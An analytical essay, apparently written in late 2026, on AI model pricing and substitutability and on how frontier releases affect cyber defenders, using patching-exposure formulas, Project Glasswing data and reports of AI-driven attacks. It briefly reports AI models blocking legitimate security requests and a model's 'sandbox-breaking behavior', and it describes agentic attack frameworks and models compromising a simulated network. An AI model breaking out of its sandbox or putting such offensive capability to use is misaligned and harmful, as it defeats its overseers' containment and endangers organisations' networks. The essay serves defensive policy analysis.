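On 17 November 2026, OpenAI's list prices per million tokens were $8 for input and $40 for output with GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 with GPT-6.2 Sol. Suppose a job takes 400,000 input tokens and 300,000 output tokens per attempt. If failed attempts have to be repeated, the average cost of a completed job is

(input cost + output cost + cost of checking) / probability of success

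Suppose also that Astra succeeds 80% of the time and Sol 40%, and that a person checks each attempt for $30 and never misses a failure.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one attempt | $15.20 | $3.80 |
| Tokens for one completed job | $19.00 | $9.50 |
| Tokens and checking for one completed job | $56.50 | $84.50 |

Sol costs a quarter as much per token and half as much per completed job if checking is free. Once checking costs more than $7.60 per attempt, Astra is the cheaper choice. A company whose software can check the work automatically should buy Sol, while a law firm should probably buy Astra. The same price list can therefore make two models close substitutes for one customer and poor substitutes for another. (The success rates are invented, and retrying works less well if a model fails in the same way each time.)

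Token prices can also mislead when models are equally good. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same list prices and the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But Artificial Analysis reported that Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable because it used far fewer tokens.

The cost per task also depends on the effort level the customer sets. CloudZero reports these figures from Artificial Analysis for 10 November.

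| Model and effort | Output price per million tokens | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, maximum | $40 | 65 | $26.54 |
| Fable 5.2, high | $40 | 62 | $9.08 |
| Fable 5.2, low | $40 | 54 | $3.10 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | $20 | 59 | $10.04 |

Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but at maximum effort it costs more per task than Fable does at high effort and scores lower. Fable 5.1 cost $12.99 per task at maximum effort. When Anthropic cut prices by 20% in November, the cost per task doubled for customers who always choose maximum effort.

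OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. The two models have the same list prices for fresh input and output, so nearly all of the cost difference must come from the number of tokens each used. OpenAI notes that Fable's results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model took over.

OpenAI says that even Luna beat Fable 5 on the same exam, at almost 99% lower cost. But on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra. Which company offers better value depends on which of these tests resembles the buyer's work.

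### The price cuts of 2026

*A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) lists OpenAI's price cut of "more than 80%" on Luna among the signs that AI models have become a commodity. OpenAI announced the cut on 30 July in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). It was exactly 80%, from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. OpenAI also cut the price of Terra, the middle model of the family, by 20% and left the price of Sol, the largest, unchanged.

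Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cut came only three weeks after the models launched. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) links it to competition from cheaper Chinese models and to customers' growing concern about costs. A promotional price of $4 and $20 for Sol followed on 21 August and was to last at least three months.

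Price competition continued in autumn. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, and GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*). The price of a Luna model had fallen by 90% for input and 92% for output in about 11 weeks. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on the same day and said it cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI had promoted Grok 4.7 on its value for money a day earlier, and that the new releases removed much of that advantage.

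By mid-November, OpenAI and Anthropic were charging identical list prices at three levels.

| OpenAI | Anthropic | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

(Haiku costs five times as much for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens.)

Identical prices suggest that each company watches the other closely and doesn't believe it can charge more per token. We can't tell from the $8 price alone whether Bertrand competition pushed both prices down to cost or the two large companies settled on matching prices well above it.

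A price cut in June 2025 is better evidence of how quickly a premium can disappear. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%, according to a Chinese news analysis, ifeng Tech's *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026).

Some Chinese companies have raised prices since the price war of May 2024. During that war, according to the same article, Alibaba cut prices by 97% and Baidu made its main models free. Start-ups whose costs were higher than the large companies' prices lost money on every sale, and some gave up training large models. In August 2025 DeepSeek, which had started the price war, raised its output price by 50%. Zhipu, now known as Z.AI, raised its prices by 67% to 100% with GLM-5 in February 2026, and in July DeepSeek doubled the price of its flagship at peak hours. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15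 per million output tokens, the same prices Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet.

These increases are evidence against the idea that open weights always push prices toward zero. They could mean that weaker suppliers have left a commodity market and the others can now cover their costs, or that Moonshot has built a better product and can charge more for it. Kimi K3's price was only mid-range, though, and by November Anthropic had cut Sonnet's price to $2 and $10.

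### Lower costs, thinner margins or subsidy

A price cut alone doesn't show that competition has removed a provider's margin. Suppose the price of a job falls from $10 to $5. If the job always cost the provider $5, competition has removed the whole margin, as expected in a commodity market. If the provider's cost has fallen from $5 to $2.50, it still keeps half the price. If the job costs $8, the provider is losing $3 each time, perhaps to win customers.

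OpenAI attributes its July cut to lower costs. Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the models, which helped reduce the cost of serving them by 20%, and its experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Even if those gains compound, they would justify a price cut of only about 30%. OpenAI also credits better routing and years of other improvements, without giving figures. But improvements that helped the whole family can't explain why Luna became 80% cheaper and Terra only 20%. Luna may have had an unusually high margin at first, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower margin where cheap open-weight models were the main competition.

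Village, which sells data software, has evidence that closed providers can produce cheap models at lower cost. It estimated which model was the most capable at each of 201 levels of spending per task. An open-weight model was the most capable at 41% of these levels in June but at 3% by the end of October, mostly because of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. Village suggests that closed providers can distil their own best models into cheap ones, and that serving more customers lowers the cost of each task.

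This weakens the common argument that open-weight models set a ceiling on what closed providers can charge. In October, OpenAI was pricing most of its cheaper models below that ceiling. But the share has swung widely before, rising from 7% in June 2025 to 52% three months later. Village's figure depends on the range of budgets, and a wider range raises October's share from 3% to 16%. The figure is also based on the prices of hosted models, so a company with its own hardware might still find open weights cheaper.

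Some AI use is subsidised. OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, of whom around 59 million paid. Serving the rest helped push its gross margin down from 40% to 33% in 2025, according to reporting by The Information that ifeng cites. OpenAI forecast internally that it would spend about $218 billion more cash than it brought in between 2026 and 2029. These figures show that it can afford to sell at a loss for years if investors keep supporting it. They don't show that it sells tokens to software companies below cost, because they also include the cost of serving free chatbot users.

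### Revenue and market shares

Customers are spending heavily on the leading models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $60 billion by July 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected it to make an operating profit of $1 billion in the third quarter, about 6% of revenue, according to ifeng. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $25 billion in February, and Tunguz puts it at around $70 billion in early October.

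High revenue doesn't show whether a product is a commodity, since oil companies also earn high revenue from selling one. The 6% operating margin is hard to interpret too, because operating profit is calculated after research and training costs. Anthropic could earn a large margin on each token and spend nearly all of it on the next model. The gross margin on each paid model would be much more informative, but the companies don't publish it.

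Tunguz also cites spending data from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Among its customers, the share of tokens that went to frontier models fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s a month later. Token use had risen by 50% since July, while prices had fallen by 41%. Multiplying the two changes gives

1.50 × 0.59 ≈ 0.89

so total spending would have fallen by about 11%. To keep spending constant after a 41% price fall, use would have to rise by about 69%. Citadel Securities, an investment firm, found that overall spending on AI was still rising, as Mills reports. Both could be right, since Ramp's customers are only part of the market.

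If Ramp's 41% is the fall in the average price paid, some of it may come from customers moving to smaller models, which would lower the average even if no provider changed a price. Such moves show that many tasks don't need the best model, but they are little evidence of whether customers consider Fable and Astra interchangeable for tasks that do.

Use on OpenRouter has spread across more providers, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash went to the top of its rankings in September after the model's use rose by 172% in a week. Some buyers can clearly switch very quickly. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch, so its figures probably overstate how easily a bank or hospital could switch.

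### What ties a customer to one provider

Switching models can be as simple as changing the model name in a program. APIYI's *gpt-6-astra is live in both the default and svip groups* (2026) tells customers that this is all they need to do to move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. However, APIYI resells access to models, so it benefits when switching looks easy, and both models in its example come from the same company. Buying from a second provider has also become simpler. Amazon's cloud service offers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so a company that already has a contract with Amazon may not need a new one to buy from either.

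Making the new model work as well as the old one can take much longer. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), GPT-6.2 changed how OpenAI's interface preserves a model's reasoning when a program edits the start of a conversation, and OpenAI published a migration guide. Fable 5.2 returns an error if a program forces it to use a particular tool, so some agents need changes before they can run on it. Customers face this kind of work even when they stay with the same provider.

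GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a scaffold can matter more than the model. The higher score came with OpenAI's own scaffold. Willison explains that this scaffold saves the model's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders can't read, and shortens long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The test cost $19,000 with OpenAI's scaffold and $26,000 with the standard one. A customer who replaces Astra with Claude in such a scaffold may see worse results even if Claude is just as capable.

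Discounts for repeated input are a smaller obstacle to switching. Providers store text that a model has already processed and charge much less to use it again. Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 has built up 200,000 tokens of context. Each further step on Fable costs 4 cents for that context, while sending it to GPT-6.2 Astra for the first time costs $1.60. The difference encourages customers to finish a job with the model that started it, but gives them no reason to use the same model for the next one.

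Contracts and habits slow switching between providers. Watkins, who teaches at the business school IMD and runs a consultancy, warns companies that a discount in exchange for a long commitment protects the provider against falling prices at the customer's expense. He recommends limiting contracts to 12 months and including the right to take prompts, workflows and test data to another provider.

Frequent releases also make switching less attractive. A company that spends $50,000 a month on one model and could save 30% with a rival's would need four months to recover $60,000 spent on adapting and testing its software. OpenAI and Anthropic now change their models and prices more often than that, so the company may reasonably keep its current provider. Providers could therefore keep their customers even if their models were nearly identical.

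Anthropic's chief financial officer says its net revenue retention exceeds 500%, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 last year spend more than $500 this year. ifeng takes this as a sign of high switching costs, but customers could be spending more because the product is useful, and they might be increasing their spending with OpenAI just as fast.

Better evidence would come from customers who had to switch. Anthropic made Fable 5 temporarily unavailable after its launch. Records of which models its customers used during that time, how much their results suffered, and how many came back would measure substitution more directly than price lists do. Fradkin's study of OpenRouter comes closest to this, but it covers early 2025 and a marketplace designed to make switching easy.

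Customers also care about things that benchmarks miss. Early testers of GPT-6.2, for example, said that the new models got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing and gave confusing answers (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). OpenAI thinks some of these testers hadn't used the final version, though it accepts that the experience could improve.

### Who calls models a commodity, and why

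Tunguz, a venture capitalist at Theory Ventures, argues that AI companies should now focus on controlling the product people use and sending each task to the most suitable model, including models made by others. OpenAI has agreed to resell open-weight models with the hosting company Baseten, and Musk has said the Grok bot will use whichever model is best for a task. Investors in software start-ups gain if models are cheap and interchangeable, because the start-ups have to buy them.

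Tunguz's premise that no company can provide the best model for every use conflicts with the essay's conclusion. If the premise is true, the models are not interchangeable, and their differences make choosing the right one valuable. Tunguz's evidence better supports a narrower claim, that many customers were paying for more capability than they needed.

Chip and cloud companies have a similar interest in cheap models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 signatories. Huang has said that free AI is good for chips and data centres. Microsoft sells computing power to companies whichever model they run. DeepSeek gives its weights away, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the advantage of closed models temporary.

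OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe that their models will continue to earn a premium. Around the time of Huang's letter, both companies were warning American officials about Chinese open-weight models. ifeng regards the warnings as an attempt to protect their prices, but the companies also had security reasons for them, so the lobbying is weak evidence of what they believe about the market. OpenAI signed the letter within a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared intelligence to a utility that people buy from OpenAI "on a meter". A utility can sell a commodity without facing competition, since many households can buy electricity from only one company.

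Watkins takes a position between these, close to Nicolas's. He argues that each model soon loses its value, but a company that keeps releasing the best one can keep charging for it. The evidence supports the first claim. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, 75 days after the older model's release. Watkins would speak of "commodity convergence" only if open-weight models followed within 12 months and the frontier models were only marginally better in practice. Open-weight models already follow in well under 12 months, but the results on freelance projects don't fit the second condition.

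The disagreement is about whether a short lead can pay for the next model. Suppose a flagship brings in $500 million a month more than it would at a commodity price, and developing its successor costs $1.5 billion. The company must stay ahead for three months to cover that cost. With a two-month lead it would lose money, however good its models are. SemiAnalysis's forecast for Anthropic implies that the company could just about cover such costs in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's internal forecast implied that OpenAI would need outside money until about 2030.

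## Attack and vulnerability records, and how much one release matters to defenders

If several providers reach similar cyber capability within months of one another, withholding one model only delays attackers until they can get the same capability elsewhere. The defences that would stop them are mostly the same whichever model they use, so a company gains more from putting those defences in place than from reacting to each launch.

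The lags measured so far fit the first premise of this argument. OpenAI released a rival to Mythos Preview after 16 days, and open weights with similar ability followed in just under seven months. The second premise, that ordinary defences stop most attacks, needs evidence from real networks.

### What each basic defence prevents

| Defence | What it prevents | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
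| Prompt patching | Break-ins through flaws that the software's maker has already fixed | Flaws that only the attacker knows about |
| Access control | One stolen account opening every system | Theft of an administrator's account |
| Strong authentication, such as passkeys | Logins with guessed, reused or stolen passwords | Flaws that can be exploited without logging in |
| Network separation | An intruder moving from an office computer to critical servers | A badly configured link between zones |
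| Logging and monitoring | Intrusions that go unnoticed for months | An attack that finishes before anyone reacts |
| Tested offline backups | Permanent loss of data, and paying a ransom to recover it | Theft and publication of the data |

A patch fixes a vulnerability regardless of whether Claude, GPT or a person would have found it. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic recommended multi-factor authentication, secure default settings and comprehensive logs, because these help even when a patch is late.

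Automated attackers do change how quickly the defences have to work. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes attacks that combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. The FBI therefore recommends starting with weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems, instead of working down a list sorted by severity. It also wants systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the action afterwards. (An executive order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.)

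The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), summarising advice from the UK's data regulator, warns that basic measures alone are not enough against AI-powered attacks and that organisations need several layers of defence. Suppose an intruder has to get past four defences, and each fails 30% of the time, independently of the others. The intruder's chance of success is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If a better model raises each failure rate to 50%, that chance rises to about 6.3%, nearly eight times as high.

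An organisation with only two of the four defences would be breached 9% of the time by attackers using the weaker model and 25% of the time by attackers using the better one. Adding the other two defences would cut the 25% to 6.3%, while keeping the better model away from attackers would cut it only to 9%. The benefit of extra layers is smaller in practice because real defences don't fail independently. For example, a stolen administrator account can defeat several at once.

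### How patching speed and the lag interact

Suppose a software maker issues a fix on day 0. Attackers gain a model that can exploit the flaw after a lag of L days, and an organisation installs the fix after P days. The organisation is exposed for

max(0, P − L) days

| Lag before attackers gain the capability | Exposure if it patches in 30 days | Exposure if it patches in 200 days |
|---|---|---|
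| 120 days | 0 days | 80 days |
| 30 days | 0 days | 170 days |

Shortening the lag by 90 days adds 90 days of exposure for the slow organisation and none for the fast one. The slow organisation can't control the lag, but it can remove its exposure in both cases by patching within 30 days.

Exposure also depends on the number of fixes. If software makers issue ten such fixes a month and the lag is 120 days, the slow organisation has about 27 exploitable flaws open at any time (10 per 30 days × 80 days). If the number of fixes rises 3.5-fold, it has about 93. A rise in the number of flaws discovered can therefore hurt slow organisations even if attackers' models don't improve.

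The example leaves out what attackers learn from the patch. By comparing the software before and after a fix, they can see where the flaw was, so they may be able to exploit it with a much weaker model than the one that found it. If developing an exploit this way takes five days, the two organisations are exposed for 25 and 195 days, whether the lag is 30 days or 120, and withholding the leading model makes no difference to either. The time defenders have to patch was already shrinking before Mythos Preview. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025.

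Some attackers exploit a flaw before a fix is available. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025. In 29% of cases, exploitation began on or before the day the flaw was publicly listed, up from 23.6% the year before. Faster patching does little to stop these attacks. Separated networks and good monitoring may still limit the damage, and a defender who finds the flaw first can prevent it.

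The example also treats every exposed day as equally dangerous, but an attacker may never try to exploit the flaw, or the vulnerable machine may not be reachable from the internet.

### The surge in disclosures

The public catalogue of known software flaws gives each one a CVE number. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. That earlier record was therefore at most about 430.

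The timing fits Anthropic's account. Its partners had been scanning their software since before the April announcement. The industry usually discloses a flaw 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first, so flaws found in March and April would often have become public in June.

But other causes also contributed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were on sale by then, and the publicity gave companies a reason to search their code with whatever model they had. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security tool, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) goes further and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

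Mozilla's results with the Firefox browser are some evidence against Schneier's view. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison was not controlled, and Mozilla may also have spent more money and staff time on the search with Mythos Preview.

The surge continued into autumn. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a speech that developers of Linux's core, or kernel, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

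Only a small part of the surge is credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVEs to the company, about 0.5% of the year's total. A Glasswing partner that uses Mythos Preview on its own products can publish the flaws under its own name, so 442 is probably a low estimate of the flaws the model helped find.

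### Have attackers exploited more flaws?

A rise in disclosed flaws matters less to defenders if attackers don't exploit those flaws. Organisations that track exploitation disagree widely on how many flaws attackers exploited in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives the highest figure. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives the CISA count, and ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026) gives Recorded Future's.

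| Who counted | Exploited flaws, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 495 |
| Flashpoint | 239 |
| Recorded Future | 215 |
| CISA (US government) | 82 |

The highest count is six times the lowest, so a trend is meaningful only within one organisation's figures. Recorded Future's count rose by 34% in a year. VulnCheck emphasises that exploited flaws fell from 1.9% to 1.4% of all CVEs. Both can be true, because the number of exploited flaws still rises if total CVEs grow by more than 36% (1.9 / 1.4 ≈ 1.36). The number matters more than the percentage to an organisation that has to deal with every exploited flaw.

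Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, also asks whether flaws found with AI are more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws on record, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). This is weak evidence about attackers who use AI themselves, because people reported most of the 1,061 flaws so that the makers could fix them, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI doesn't normally register it and credit the tool.

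These figures end in June, when the most capable hacking models still had safeguards or restricted access. Recorded Future (2026) concluded that most AI-enabled attacks in that period added AI to existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous operations. At the start of November, British officials still had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in disclosures.

### Attacks since September

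On 24 November the NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defences. They combined these with cheap open-weight models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

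According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The frameworks were faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC thinks best practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

This is the most direct evidence for the single-release argument. The attackers didn't need the latest restricted model, and the victims mostly lacked defences that experts had recommended for years. It also supports an earlier NCSC forecast that, by 2027, AI tools would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Even government-linked hackers often exploited flaws that already had patches, according to the agency's annual review.

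This evidence is biased, though, because the NCSC can only judge attacks that somebody has detected and reported. A very capable model used quietly against a well-defended company would be less likely to appear in its records than a noisy framework used against a badly defended one. The share of attacks that basic defences would prevent may therefore be lower than the NCSC's experience suggests.

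Other countries reported increases too. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from under seven to about 52. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but the total doesn't show how many.

The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement worldwide since at least October. The same week, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner. Neither agency gave a number that could be compared with the previous year's. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

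### Why the records can't isolate one model

ARTEX, the framework that the NCSC and the FBI discuss most, came out in July as an open-source testing tool. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in the same month, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Attacks rose from September. Any of these releases could have contributed, as could cheaper access or a few criminal groups becoming more active.

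Victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. They see network traffic, file names and login attempts. The FBI's guidance explains how to recognise the ARTEX framework, for example by its bursts of requests or the word "artex" in a file name, but these signs don't identify the model it runs on. An attacker could keep the framework and switch models without the victim noticing.

After a public warning, organisations look harder for AI-driven attacks and are more likely to report one, so the number of reports can rise faster than the number of attacks. Attacks can also be counted in the wrong month, such as when a company discovers in December that someone broke in during August.

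If reports double in the two months after a release, the cause could be the new model, a free framework, or victims becoming twice as likely to report the same number of attacks. Nobody can tell which without knowing which models the attackers used. Although the records are good evidence of which weaknesses attackers exploit, they are poor evidence of how much one model added.

### When one release does matter

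AISI's results on the Zero Energy range are evidence against the single-release argument's assumption that defences which stop today's models will also stop the next one. The simulated company followed many recommended practices, including a dedicated computer for administrators and encrypted or signed internal traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. According to Zorz, the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

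The NCSC responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet official security standards. It also thinks any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. A jump by a single provider's models therefore changed official advice.

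The fundamentals of the NCSC's advice stayed the same, and the main change was urgency. It asked organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, remove old equipment that they can't patch or monitor, and install fixes on the remaining internet-facing systems within hours instead of days. In the patching example, an organisation that took 30 days was safe with either lag, but it would be far too slow by the new standard.

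AISI also warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The simulation had no security team, and AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in that setup. A company with both might have stopped the same models.

Attack speed and scale also give defenders a reason to care about the best model. At each model's median cost of completing Zero Energy, $10,000 would pay for about 23 such attacks with GPT-6 Astra and 59 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If attackers' budgets stay the same, the share of targets they compromise would have to drop by about 61% to keep the number of victims constant.

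Basic security is also less of a deterrent when attacks take few resources. Lewis Silkin compares criminals to burglars who choose an unlocked door over one with even a flimsy lock. But an attacker who can repeatedly test every company has less reason to skip those with weak defenses.

How much a particular release matters therefore depends on the defender. It hardly matters to a company with unpatched servers and reused passwords, because attackers can already break in using older, cheaper models. Only the most capable models seriously threaten a bank or laboratory with good basic security, so a jump in frontier capability can greatly change its risk. Software makers also have reason to watch releases, since a new model may find flaws in their code that the last one missed.

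### What Project Glasswing's head start achieved

Anthropic designed Project Glasswing to let defenders search important software for vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The patching formula can be extended to show when such a head start works. Count from the day a defender finds a flaw. Let F be the days until the maker issues a fix, P the further days until an organisation installs it, and A the days until attackers can find the flaw themselves. The organisation is exposed for

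max(0, F + P − A) days

Withholding the model increases A, helping maintainers work faster reduces F, and good patching reduces P. According to Anthropic, high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If F is 14 days and P is 30, they total 44 days. Attackers who need 211 days, the time from Anthropic's announcement to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, would be far too late to use the flaw, while attackers who need only 16 days would have 28 days to use it. But if maintainers don't hear about the flaw for 200 days, even attackers who need 211 days would have 33 days to use it.

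That queue has been the project's main problem. By 22 May, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws of all severities. It had reported an estimated 530 of the serious ones to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

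The backlog then grew. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings and 15 of the fixes had come since September.

The 0.6% figure (217 divided by 37,966) understates the project's usefulness, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that nearly five months after the launch, maintainers had received about 2,300 findings that were still valid and had fixed 202, or 9%. That rate may be too low, since Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 patched findings at the time. Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Schneier had complained in June that Anthropic released too little data for outsiders to check its claims.

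Many findings may also be less urgent than Anthropic suggested, and maintainers have less reason to hurry when they consider a flaw less dangerous. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

The open-source backlog is a poor guide to partners' own products, where the people who find a flaw can also fix it. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its Firefox vulnerabilities, and one Palo Alto Networks release included over five times as many patches as usual. The head start seems to have worked best for large companies with their own security teams, and worst for volunteer projects that many companies depend on.

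VulnCheck calls the results "underwhelming", partly because attackers had exploited only two of Anthropic's 442 CVEs. This figure could mean that most of the flaws were harmless, or that defenders had enough of a head start to fix the dangerous ones before attackers could use them. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which flaws they can safely leave for later, so it has an interest in the first explanation.

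The project also gave ordinary defenders more work. In May the NCSC told organisations, in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, to prepare for a large number of fixes. Each fix closes a hole for those who install it but may also show attackers where to find that hole in unpatched systems. A head start that ends in thousands of published patches therefore helps organisations that install them quickly, but it can harm those that take longer.

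### Access limits and rules about releases

Access limits are most useful when the time they gain leads to fixes, but they also keep defenders outside the chosen group from using the model. The general public waited 63 days after Anthropic's announcement for a comparable model, Fable 5.

Filters are a less drastic limit than withholding a model, but they block some legitimate security work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If that is right, defenders got more use out of the model without losing any safety. Filters can't help once attackers have open weights they can run themselves. Illegal resale weakens identity checks, because the provider may not know who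 is really using an account.

ARTEX shows how hard it can be to restrict a tool after its release. ThreatRoundup reports that the code disappeared from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Scans up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but the removal didn't stop the tool from spreading.

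A rule that delays releases is only as strong as its coverage. Suppose one provider has a dangerous capability ready on day 0, a rival on day 16, and an open-weight developer in another country on day 211. If only the first provider waits 90 days, attackers gain access on day 16. If the rule covers both closed providers, they gain access on day 90. If both have to wait a year, attackers can download the open weights on day 211, and the rest of the delay achieves nothing. Policy therefore gains more from covering every model above a given level of capability than from singling out one company's launch. (GPT-5.5's public version had stricter filters, so the real delay in spring was longer than 16 days for some kinds of attack.)

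The British government is also paying for measures that don't depend on any particular release. It plans to spend £70 million on a centre that uses AI to find vulnerabilities across the economy, and £60 million on the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. It will also consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Liability would give software makers a reason to ship fewer flaws and to fix them faster, which would reduce F, the time to fix, in the formula.

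The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own their networks and can monitor and change them. But David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. If both are right, a delay of a few months matters more now than it will once those defences are reliable.

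The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber capability during 2027. According to KBY Technologies, it bases this on AISI's reports that open-weight models lag by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in early September, so that lag would end between early January and early March. An organisation that starts replacing its unpatchable systems in December would have one to three months before attackers may be able to download a model with that capability.
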